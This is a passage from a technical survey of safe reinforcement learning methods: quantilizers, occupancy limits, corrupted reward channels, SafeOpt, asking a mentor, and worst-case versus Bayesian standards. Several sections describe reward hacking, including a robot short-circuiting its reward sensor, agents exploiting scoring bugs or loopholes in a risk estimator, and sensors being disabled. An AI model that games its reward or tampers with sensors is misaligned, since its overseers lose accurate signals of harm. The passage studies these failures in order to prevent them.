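|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the reference | 13.3 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Switch to the large position at once | 90.1 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Switch at once, to medium with probability 0.75 or large with probability 0.25 | 56.35 | 4.5 | 33.85 |

If the reference also keeps whatever position it switches to, the last policy, which is quantilal, is 36 times as likely as the reference to switch to the large position at the first step, but spends only 4.5 times as much discounted time there. With the risky loan, each action was only twice as likely, but visits to the dangerous state were about a million times as frequent. So a limit on action probabilities can be much stricter or much looser than a limit on visits.

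Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy never needs to use its history. Any policy that does has a *Markov* counterpart, which depends only on the current state and the time. In each state at each time, the counterpart takes each action with the average probability that the original took it there. Both policies start in the same states, so they reach each state equally often at the second step, then at the third, and so on. The guaranteed value depends only on these frequencies, so it is the same for both policies.

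If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, we can average the action probabilities over time as well. The discounted visits again stay the same, so the policy can be *stationary*, depending only on the current state. An ordinary optimal policy can also be deterministic, but a quantilal policy often has to choose at random, as in the example, to avoid visiting one state too often.

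Linear programming can find the best guaranteed value in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and Kosoy later noted that the same is true of the exact policy. In one formulation, the unknowns are the multiplier k and how often the policy takes each action in each state. The visits must be consistent with the MDP's starting probabilities and transitions, and no state may receive more than k times the visits it receives under the reference. The program maximises average reward minus h · k. These conditions are all linear, and the policy chooses each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state.

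For a stationary reference, the best guaranteed value also converges to a finite limit as discounting weakens, so putting more weight on the distant future doesn't by itself make the guarantee collapse.

### Limiting whole sequences or limiting visits

An occupancy measure adds up visits to a state and action over all the sequences that pass through them. Jia and colleagues point out that the largest ratio between two policies' visits therefore never exceeds the largest ratio between their probabilities of whole sequences, and can be exponentially smaller.

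*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018), a paper on estimating one policy's rewards from recordings of another, gives an example of how large the gap can be. An agent moves around a circle of states. If one policy steps clockwise with probability 0.9 and otherwise anticlockwise, and the other does the reverse, some sequences of twenty steps are 9²⁰ times as likely under one policy as under the other, or about 12 billion billion times. But in the long run both policies spend the same share of their time in every state, so they are equally safe if harm depends only on the current state. If harm also depends on the action, one policy's long-run average harm is at most 9 times the other's.

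A limit on visits doesn't constrain the order of events, such as whether the agent ever completes an anticlockwise lap. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues make a related point, that long-run visit ratios don't determine the probability of reaching a state within a given time. Suppose the reference enters a dangerous state in 1% of runs and stays for a hundred steps, while the policy enters it in every run but leaves after one step. Ignoring discounting, both average one step per run in the state, so the visit ratio is 1. But if entering the state triggers a crash that can happen only once, the policy is a hundred times as likely to crash.

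Designers can fix this by recording more in the state, for example whether the crash has already happened. The moment of the crash then counts as a separate state, which the policy visits a hundred times as often as the reference does. If the state records the complete history, limiting visits is the same as limiting whole sequences. Designers can therefore also choose an assumption between Taylor's two extremes by deciding how much of the past to record.

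*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that sequence ratios are unnecessary when the environment is an MDP. Taylor's trading example is not an MDP if the designers' state leaves out the other computer's record. If they include the record, the finished program is part of a state that the reference almost never reaches, so a limit on visits rules the policy out. But the designers would have to know that the record matters. A million-bit record also has 2^1,000,000 possible values, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states would be impractical.

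Experiments give some support to limiting visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested penalties on tasks that included traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, each with a flawed stated reward. Penalising changes in occupancy improved the true reward in all of their environments. When they penalised changes in action probabilities instead, they found it hard in some environments to prevent reward hacking while still improving much on the reference policy. They penalised a neural network's estimate of the divergence between occupancy measures, without strictly limiting the divergence itself, so Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply to these results.

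*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less encouraging results from simple grid environments. It compares a safe starting policy with one trained on the flawed reward and one trained on the true reward, and tests whether any strength of occupancy penalty ranks the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. In many cases, none does. For example, no strength can work when the reward hack scores higher on the flawed reward than the real improvement does and its occupancy is no further from the safe policy's. Any penalty strong enough to prevent the hack then also prevents the improvement.

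## Can a system learn what is costly while it acts and keep the guarantee?

A system can learn about costs while it acts and still keep harm within a limit, but only if its designers already know how its observations relate to the true costs. Most methods also need a safe starting point or a person to ask. Such a system can eventually move much further from the reference than the density cap allows, because it has evidence about particular actions.

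### When the feedback may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what a system can learn if its reward signal is unreliable. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the robot sees only a reading determined by a *corruption function*. Its *regret* is how much less true reward it earns than a policy that knew the true rewards from the start.

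Everitt and colleagues consider rewards that take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, where every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. They prove that any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that every reading stays the same. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. If the best policy in the first world earns M and the worst earns m, the best policy in the mirror world earns t − m. The robot's regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to M − m, so at least one regret is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

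For example, in a house with only a shower and a kitchen, a robot that always stays in one of them could lose a full point per step, the worst possible loss. Spending half its time in each limits the loss to half a point per step, and learning from the readings cannot reduce it further.

### What quantilizing recovers

Everitt and colleagues then add two assumptions. The first is that corruption is limited. The designers may know some states where the readings are accurate, and at most a fixed number of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The second is that the environment is easy. The system can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. Good states are also common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

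Maximising the readings can still fail almost completely. With n risky states, of which at least two may be corrupt, some sets of possible worlds satisfy both assumptions but give a reward maximiser a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 for a hundred states. The same is true even of a Bayesian agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward, except under some unusually balanced priors. After exploring, this agent settles on whichever state looks best given the readings, but in another possible world that produces exactly the same readings, that state is nearly worthless.

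A quantilizing agent does better. It visits every state, then picks at random from all the states with a reading of at least δ, and stays in the one it picked. If at most a fraction p of all states are corrupt and δ = 1 − √p, its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √p)².

With 1,000 states and one corrupt state, p is 0.001 and δ is about 0.968. At least 32 states have readings of at least δ, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time. Otherwise it earns at least 0.968 per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least about 0.938, and its regret is at most about 0.06.

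This is close to the earlier floor on a quantilizer's overall performance when the reference chooses states uniformly. The hidden loss averages at most 0.001 under that reference, and keeping the top 3.16% of states multiplies that bound by about 32, which gives a floor of 0.937. Here the assumption that few states are corrupt limits the average hidden loss, as the assumption that the reference does little harm did earlier.

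As before, the choice of reference matters. Suppose that one action leads to a good state and 999 others all lead to the same corrupt state. A maximiser that sometimes acts at random will still spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states rather than among the thousand actions, so it picks the good state half the time.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the agents on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which gave a reading of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, quantilizing agents averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, while Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged about 0.01. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents averaged 0.05 to 0.38, and the strictest threshold did worst. Most of the grid was worth only 0.1, so the grid didn't satisfy the assumption that good states are common. A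 more general version of the agent can handle environments where it can't stay in one place, but its bound is often weak, and Everitt and colleagues call its definition unsuitable for practical implementation.

### Feedback from somewhere else

Quantilizing limits the damage from false readings without finding out which ones are false. A system can do better if it can learn about a state without being in it. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person there whether standing in the shower is any good. If the shower only damages the sensors of a robot standing in it, the answer will be accurate.

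Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. In each state, the system receives a reading for a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. Suppose at most b states give false readings. The system can then learn the entire true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a state known to give true readings or from more than 2b states. In the second case, it accepts the majority reading. With b = 10, it needs readings from 21 states, because at most ten can be false and the remaining eleven or more will agree on the true value. The Bayesian agent that failed earlier then has zero regret per step in the long run.

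In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system can observe each state only from within that state, so it can't take a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues argue that careful human evaluations in the lab, or stories that describe many kinds of situation, could realistically provide enough viewpoints. But the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the system is. If the evaluator has a mistaken belief about showers, the evaluations from all 21 viewpoints may be wrong in the same way.

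The theorem also lets the system visit every state while it learns. In the model this does no permanent damage, because the system can always get back. A trading system can't learn what a market crash costs this way, because it can't undo the crash.

### Expanding a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only actions it has already shown to be safe. One application is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some patterns could be painful. Doctors can start from a pattern they know to be safe and move gradually to others.

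SafeOpt needs a safe starting point, a limit on how fast cost can change from one action to a similar one, and a way to measure cost. (The original version keeps a reward above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.) If L is the steepest possible slope, an action x′ is safe whenever some measured action x satisfies

c(x) + L · distance(x, x′) ≤ threshold.

Suppose actions lie on a line, the starting action is at 0 with a cost of 0.2, the cost has a slope of at most 1, and an action is safe if its cost is at most 1. Cost can rise by at most 0.8 over a distance of 0.8, so every action within that distance is safe. The system tries the action at 0.8 and measures a cost of 0.3. This leaves room for a rise of 0.7, so the safe set now extends to 1.5. If measurements can be wrong by 0.05, the system has to add 0.05 to each reading, including the first. The safe set then reaches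 only 0.75 at first, and a reading of 0.3 there extends it to 1.4.

SafeOpt estimates costs with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a range of plausible values for each action. It repeatedly tries the most uncertain action among those that might be the best and those that might expand the safe set. With high probability, every action it tries is safe, and after a finite number of tries it finds an action within a chosen error of the best one it can safely reach. Unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't need a reference distribution, and it can end up always taking an action that no human has ever taken.

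However, SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap. Suppose costs exceed 1 between 3 and 4 but are low again beyond 4. To show that an action beyond the gap is safe, the system would need to measure an action before the gap and find that the cost would stay within the threshold all the way across, even if it rose as steeply as possible. But then every action in between would also be safe, so there would be no gap. More measurements can't help, because a cost function that stays high beyond the gap would fit them equally well.

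*BOATS* (2024), a study of controlling heat-driven sound oscillations, shows this in a simulation. The safe settings were 0.5 to 9 and 12.5 to 15, and the best was 14. SafeOpt started in the first region and found the best setting there, but never reached 14. More recent methods still have this limit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, guarantees only the best action within a subset of the possibilities.

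One way to keep the guarantee while learning is to interrupt an experiment before it does harm. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) applies this to robots. The method first learns the states from which a backup controller can rescue the robot. It then tries controllers that may be unsafe, from other regions of the parameter space, and switches to the backup when the robot nears the edge of the states it can be rescued from. Under suitable assumptions about the robot's dynamics, it finds the best safe controller overall. The backup needs time to act before the harm occurs, as it has when a pendulum starts to fall, so this approach would not help a trader whose order causes a crash before it can be recalled.

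The slope limit is also a strong assumption. If the true slope in the example were 2, the action at 0.8 could have a cost of 1.8, so the first experiment might exceed the cost limit. SafeOpt's statistical guarantee also depends on a known bound on the complexity of the cost function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that this bound is so hard to obtain that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proposes a variant that doesn't need the complexity bound but still relies on a known slope limit.

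SafeOpt also limits only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought to measure, such as pain.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy as the safe starting point for systems that take many steps. Its algorithm, SOOPER, has a budget for the total expected cost of each episode, with later costs discounted. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. It takes the action if the total is within the budget and otherwise switches to the cautious policy.

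Suppose the budget is 10 points and the system has already used 4. Ignoring discounting, if a new action followed by the cautious policy would cost at most 5 more, the system can take the action. If the estimated maximum is 7, it has to fall back on the cautious policy.

SOOPER learns a model of how the world responds and practises in simulation, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the system would have to fall back on the cautious policy, and the system then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. So the system learns to avoid the fallback when it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain, which helps it discover that more policies are safe.

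The theory assumes that the cautious policy stays within the budget under every model of the world the designers initially consider plausible. It also assumes that random disturbances are Gaussian, and that there are known limits on how fast the world's responses, rewards and costs change and on how complex the responses are. With high probability, the system then stays within the budget in every episode. If the world is smooth enough, the system's average shortfall from the best safe policy also shrinks to zero. The system can therefore perform far better than the cautious policy, because that policy no longer limits how likely any action can be.

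SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated tasks, whose physics differed from what the cautious policy had trained on, and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid tyres, it learned to earn roughly twice the cautious policy's reward while staying within the limit. These experiments used neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so they support the approach but don't confirm the theorem's assumptions. The method also resets the system after each episode. Wendl and colleagues describe learning without resets as an open problem, which is important for systems whose mistakes can't be undone.

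*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar safeguard without a model of the world. Its bound on expected cost during training depends on how accurately the system has learned the lowest cost achievable from each situation. If this estimate is too low, the system can exceed its cost budget. The paper also shows why blocking every risky action can be too strict. In one example, the budget is 0.5, a risky action has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, and a safe action has a cost and reward of 0. Taking the risky action half the time uses the whole budget and gives an average reward of 0.5, while blocking it gives no reward.

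### Learning a cost built from known parts

With stronger structural assumptions, a system can avoid both unsafe gaps and the need for a slope limit. *Set-valued regression and cautious suboptimization* (Eising and Cortés, 2025) assumes that the cost is linear in known features, such as an action's size and the square of that size, and that measurement errors have a known limit.

Their method keeps every set of feature weights that fits the measurements. It then chooses the nearby action with the lowest worst-case cost over those weights, takes new measurements around that action, discards the weights that no longer fit, and repeats. The true weights are never discarded, so the worst-case cost is an upper limit on the true cost of the chosen action. This limit never rises from one round to the next, and it falls whenever the chosen action changes.

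The guarantee also requires the first measurements to show that the cost function is strictly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. With such a function, the actions whose cost is below any given threshold form a single connected region, so the system can't miss a second one.

In a simulation with two-dimensional actions, the true cost was 1 plus the squared distance from the origin. The system started at (3, 3), where the cost is 19, and its first measurements gave an upper limit of 21.74. Moving to about (2.5, 2.5) lowered the limit to 16.74 and the true cost to 13.48. The system couldn't move directly to the origin, the best action, because the data were still consistent with a cost of 136.45 there. Over 100 rounds, it moved close to the origin.

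Eising and Cortés prove that the expected gap between the system's cost and the best cost shrinks to zero if the errors are uniformly random within their limit. Without random errors, the system can get stuck. When they used the same error in every round, it settled at about (0.15, 0.15) instead of the origin.

They call the procedure safe at each step, but this applies only to the chosen action, not to the measurements around it. In the simulation, one measurement after the first move was a full unit to the side, where the true cost is about 19.5, above the chosen action's limit of 16.74. If measuring means taking an action, as with a drug dose, the designers need to limit the cost of measurements too.

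### Asking a mentor

All these methods need something they can measure without causing a disaster. Suppose a control panel has two unlabelled buttons, one that starts a machine and one that destroys it. A system that presses one to find out has an even chance of destroying the machine, however well it learns from results, so it needs to ask someone who knows which button is which.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand any decision to a *mentor*, which is a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps a set of the most plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over that set. This pessimism makes the agent less likely to try new things, so it learns about unfamiliar options largely from what the mentor does.

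In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The proof requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers. The theorem gives neither a fixed number of queries nor the amount by which the agent may exceed the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, even if the designers didn't think to forbid it. For this to hold, the agent must take seriously the possibility that the event would be ruinous, which no observation contradicts if the event has never happened. The same is true of good events that have never happened, so this caution, like the density cap, can also prevent a novel success. The agent is also idealised, since it reasons over far more models than any real computer could handle.

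Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* (2019) gives a stronger guarantee of performance by assuming more about the mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that permanently reduces what the system can achieve, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The system learns which actions are safe by watching the advisor, and which are best by testing its hypotheses about the world. Its average shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks to zero as the time horizon grows, so it can do much better than the advisor. It only occasionally asks the advisor to act for it, because each time the advisor does, the system either sees a safe action or gets evidence that helps it rule out hypotheses.

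In the running example, suppose the reference is an advisor of this kind. Once the advisor has taken action 1,000, the system can infer that the action isn't a trap and take it every time, scoring 1,000 points instead of the advisor's average of 500.5. The advisor's behaviour in effect supplies a known-safe set. However, a human who makes a fatal mistake once in a million decisions would violate Kosoy's assumption, even though they might be an excellent reference for a quantilizer. Her analysis also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

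In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied a mentor who may have to deal with endlessly varied situations. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the system tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound quickly, so a system that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand rounds.

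They first show that, in general, a system must keep asking for help in a roughly constant share of rounds, or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They avoid this by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for standard online learning, and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The second assumption resembles SafeOpt's slope limit, with the mentor's advice in place of measurements. The system asks for help when a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. As the number of rounds grows, the share in which it asks falls toward zero, and so does any shortfall between its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

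In 2025, Plaut, Zhu, Russell and another co-author extended the approach to environments where actions change later situations, sometimes irreversibly. The total number of queries and the total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than time. Both papers compare the system with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy. A system with these guarantees can eventually work almost without supervision, but it might never outperform the mentor.

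## Is the worst case the right standard?

The worst-case standard makes most sense when a capable system might find ways to cause harm that its designers failed to imagine. If the designers can list the plausible cost functions, or give them probabilities, other standards usually allow more useful behaviour. But those standards can fail completely if the list leaves out the true cost function.

### Optimisation selects errors

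The main argument for the worst case is that maximising a flawed goal favours actions that exploit the flaws, even if nobody put them there to defeat the system. Suppose ten of the 1,000 actions in the running example, at random places in the ranking, exploit a bug that adds 1,000 points to the stated score and does nothing useful. The reference takes one of these actions 1% of the time. A maximiser always takes one, because each of them outscores every ordinary action. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps all ten and takes one of them 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the reference and the most the bound allows.

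But this selection works only through the stated score. A system that always takes action 500 has a 1% chance of hitting a bug, the same as the reference, yet under the bound it counts as a thousand times as dangerous. So the argument supports guarding only against errors among high-scoring actions, not against every conceivable cost function.

Designers who understand the errors can also correct for them. If they know that the bug adds 1,000 points, they can rule out every action that scores above 1,000, and the system will still earn close to 1,000 points. But their correction may contain mistakes too, and a strong optimiser will favour actions that exploit those. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the risk of each action before an agent takes it, but lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned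 to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### Nature is not an adversary

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) objects that planning for the worst reward function makes systems too cautious. A robot might avoid a patch of red floor in case it is lava, and a self-driving car might never merge onto a busy highway.

The running example shows how little the bound can achieve if harm is scattered at random. Suppose exactly one of the thousand actions is harmful, with a cost of 5,000 points, and each is equally likely to be the harmful one. On any single choice, every policy then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking the harmful action, so its expected cost is 5 points. After costs, the maximiser averages 995 points and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 945.5, so the quantilizer gives up 49.5 points without reducing expected harm.

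The maximiser and the quantilizer carry different risks over many choices. If the same action stays harmful for a thousand choices and nobody notices in time, the maximiser has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5 million points, while the quantilizer has a 1-in-10 chance of losing about 50,000. The average loss is the same, but an operator who couldn't survive the larger loss has a good reason to prefer the quantilizer.

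The objection also depends on the assumption that harm is equally likely everywhere. This is a substantial claim about costs, and it is false in the bug example, where quantilizing reduces the rate of bad actions from 100% to 10%.

### A cautious action and a bold one

Suppose the designers have narrowed the hidden costs down to two hypotheses. After subtracting those costs, a cautious action is worth 1 point under both. A bold action is worth 0.9 points under the bad hypothesis and 10 under the good one.

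Write V_i(π) for a policy's average value under hypothesis i. *Maximin* chooses the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over i of V_i(π)].

The worst result is 1 for the cautious action and 0.9 for the bold one, so the cautious action is the maximin choice. Choosing it means giving up a possible gain of 9 points to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

*Minimax regret* instead compares each policy with the best one in hindsight. If V_i* is the highest value that any policy could have under hypothesis i, minimax regret chooses the policy that achieves

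min over π of [max over i of (V_i* − V_i(π))].

The cautious action has a regret of 9 under the good hypothesis. The bold action's largest regret is 0.1, so the bold action is the minimax-regret choice.

Now suppose the bold action is worth −1,000 under the bad hypothesis instead of 0.9. Its largest regret rises to 1,001, while the cautious action's is still 9, so both standards favour caution. Minimax regret starts to favour caution when the bold action's value under the bad hypothesis falls below −8.

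If the system can randomise, minimax regret still recommends the bold action about 0.9% of the time in the severe version. This reduces the largest regret only from 9 to about 8.92, which seems too little to justify a nearly 1% chance of losing 1,000 points. If the good outcome were worth 10,000 points instead of 10, minimax regret would recommend the bold action 91% of the time, so a large enough imagined benefit can justify a high risk of disaster under this rule.

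*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to systems that act repeatedly and have uncertain rewards. The method needs a set of rewards that contains the true one, but not how likely each one is. If the chosen policy's largest regret is 2 points, no other policy could do more than 2 points better on average, whichever reward in the set is true. Regan and Boutilier prefer this standard to maximin because it penalises a policy only where another policy would have done better.

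They also used it to decide which questions to ask a user. In simulated problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, questions chosen this way covered 12% of the state–action pairs, compared with 68% for questions chosen by maximin. However, the maximin policies were much quicker to compute.

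Switching to minimax regret barely changes the result if the set still contains every non-negative cost function with an average of at most 5 points under the reference. With that set, the largest regret in the running example is 99.5 points for the quantilizer with q = 0.1 and 4,999 points for the maximiser. Narrowing the set of possible costs improves usefulness more here than changing the standard does.

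### Improving on a baseline

A hypothesis that makes every policy look bad gives the designers no reason to prefer one policy over another. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore compare a new policy with the current one, called the baseline B, under the same hypothesis:

max over π of [min over i of (V_i(π) − V_i(B))].

If the true hypothesis is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline on average, because keeping the baseline always gives an improvement of zero.

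A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst result is at least as good as the baseline's best. If the baseline is worth 2 points under one hypothesis and 1 under another, it would fail this test against itself. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, one alternative is worth 3 and 1 under these hypotheses, and another is worth 2 under both. Using each alternative half the time gives 2.5 and 1.5, half a point better than the baseline under either hypothesis. The test would reject this mixture because its worst result, 1.5, is below the baseline's best, 2.

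Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the reward is known but the effects of actions are uncertain. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle. Brown and colleagues, for example, use linear programming to make the same kind of comparison over a sample of reward functions. Syed and Schapire also treat the reward as uncertain, in a game where an adversary picks the feature weights.

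The result depends heavily on the baseline. If people currently take the cautious action, the bold action fails even in the mild version, because it could be 0.1 points worse. If people currently do something worth 0.8 points under the bad hypothesis and 5 under the good one, the bold action is better under both, while the cautious action could be 4 points worse. Designers therefore need a baseline whose harm they are willing to accept.

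### Putting probabilities on cost functions

If the designers can give each hypothesis a probability p_i, they can maximise the average value:

max over π of Σ p_i V_i(π).

With equal probabilities, the bold action averages 5.45 points in the mild version and −495 in the severe one. In the severe version, it is worth taking only if the probability of the bad hypothesis is below about 0.9%. This approach gives the best average result if the probabilities are right, but it doesn't limit the harm under any particular hypothesis.

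*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the probabilities from the stated goal, which it treats as evidence about what the designer wants and interprets in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass, but she forgets about lava, which the robot later encounters.

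Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. The probability of w, given the stated reward and the training environment, is proportional to

P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior probability, φ contains the average features of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training, and β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have stated.

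The training environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero in φ for every reward the designer could have stated. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats lava separately from other terrain, the probabilities for its weight don't change, so the designer's failure to mention lava doesn't count as evidence that lava is harmless.

Maximising the average reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it is equivalent to using the average weights. If lava's average weight is near zero, the robot would drive straight through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample plausible weights and choose the route with the best worst-case reward over the sample, so the worst case covers only rewards that the evidence leaves plausible. In simple simulations where the robot could identify each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava. It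 also avoided lava when it had only raw observations, but did less well when a classifier first labelled everything as dirt, grass or target.

Worst-case planning over rewards also needs a zero point. If we score routes A and B relative to B, then B scores zero under every hypothesis, and the robot takes A only if A is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and got the best results with one that in effect assigns zero to the robot's behaviour in training. They acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer.

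### Averaging over the worst hypotheses

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average value over the worst share of hypotheses, such as the worst 5% by probability. If the share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks it approaches the worst case. Brown and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

λ · (average value) + (1 − λ) · CVaR,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the designers care about ordinary performance.

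We can apply CVaR to the example where one unknown action costs 5,000 points and each of the thousand is equally likely to be that action:

| Hypotheses averaged | Always action 1,000 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 995 | 945.5 |
| Worst 10% | 950 | 900.5 |
| Worst 5% | 900 | 900.5 |
| Worst 1% | 500 | 900.5 |
| Single worst | −4,000 | 900.5 |

The maximiser does better on average across hypotheses and over the worst 10% of them. The two are almost equal over the worst 5%, and the quantilizer does far better over the worst 1%. Much of the disagreement about the worst case is therefore disagreement about how much weight to give unlikely hypotheses.

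Brown and colleagues tested their method on a simulated factory where replacing parts is expensive and neglecting them has an uncertain cost, usually low but occasionally very high. A policy that maximised average value never replaced anything. A policy optimised only for the worst 1% of sampled hypotheses always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ, which balance these two objectives, produced policies that were much safer in the worst cases for a small loss in average value.

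In a second test, their method beat a fully adversarial one on both average and tail performance. The adversarial policy avoided suspicious cells but wandered, because its objective was to match a demonstrator's behaviour exactly. However, the comparison favoured their method because it used the same probabilities the method had optimised for. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how a system that combines CVaR with a baseline can outperform a demonstrator, by departing from the demonstrator where the probabilities clearly favour doing so and imitating elsewhere.

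CVaR can still give little weight to a severe but improbable harm. Suppose the bad hypothesis in the severe version has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It makes up only 0.2% of the worst 5%, so the bold action has a CVaR of about 8 points and scores higher than the cautious action despite the possible loss of 1,000. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

The table below compares the standards on the cautious and bold actions. The two hypotheses have equal probability where a standard needs probabilities, and the cautious action is the baseline.

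| Standard | Bad outcome 0.9 | Bad outcome −1,000 | What the designers must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Cautious | Cautious | A set containing the true costs | The highest possible floor on average value |
| Minimax regret | Bold | Cautious | A set containing the true costs | A limit on the shortfall from the best policy |
| Improvement on a baseline | Cautious | Cautious | A set containing the true costs, and a trusted baseline | At least the baseline's average value |
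| Average value | Bold | Cautious | The probability of each hypothesis | The best average, if the probabilities are right |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Cautious | Cautious | The probability of each hypothesis | The best tail average, if the probabilities are right |

The quantilizer's bound requires only that costs are non-negative and that the reference does little harm on average, so it can be used without listing hypotheses or assigning them probabilities.

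### Cautious Bayesian bounds

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is true. Their method ignores theories that have become too improbable and uses the most pessimistic prediction of harm among the rest. Averaging all the members' predictions could be dangerous if the member with the true theory is in the minority. Always trusting the most pessimistic member would be safe, but would let a wildly implausible theory block useful actions.

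The method ranks theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. For example, suppose that α = 0.0004 and four theories make these predictions about an action:

| Theory's probability | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | Yes |
| 30% | 1% | Yes |
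| 9.99% | 20% | Yes |
| 0.01% | 90% | No |

The average prediction is about 2.3%, the cautious bound is 20%, and the worst case over all four theories is 90%.

Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ · P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the cautious bound, however long the system runs. If P* is 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. The designers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know P* and have to guess how small α should be.

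A very small α can make the system useless. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten slot machines that exploded if they paid out too much. There were 1,024 equally likely reward vectors, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below about 0.00005. The system rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, and explosions were frequent when it was close to 1. The researchers leave open how to limit excessive caution, since a theory in which harmless actions are wrongly classed as harmful may fit any amount of data.

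The method can also offer some protection against tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, the two make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. A small enough α will probably keep both theories. If the true theory counts disabling the sensors as harmful, the system can avoid disabling them even the first time.

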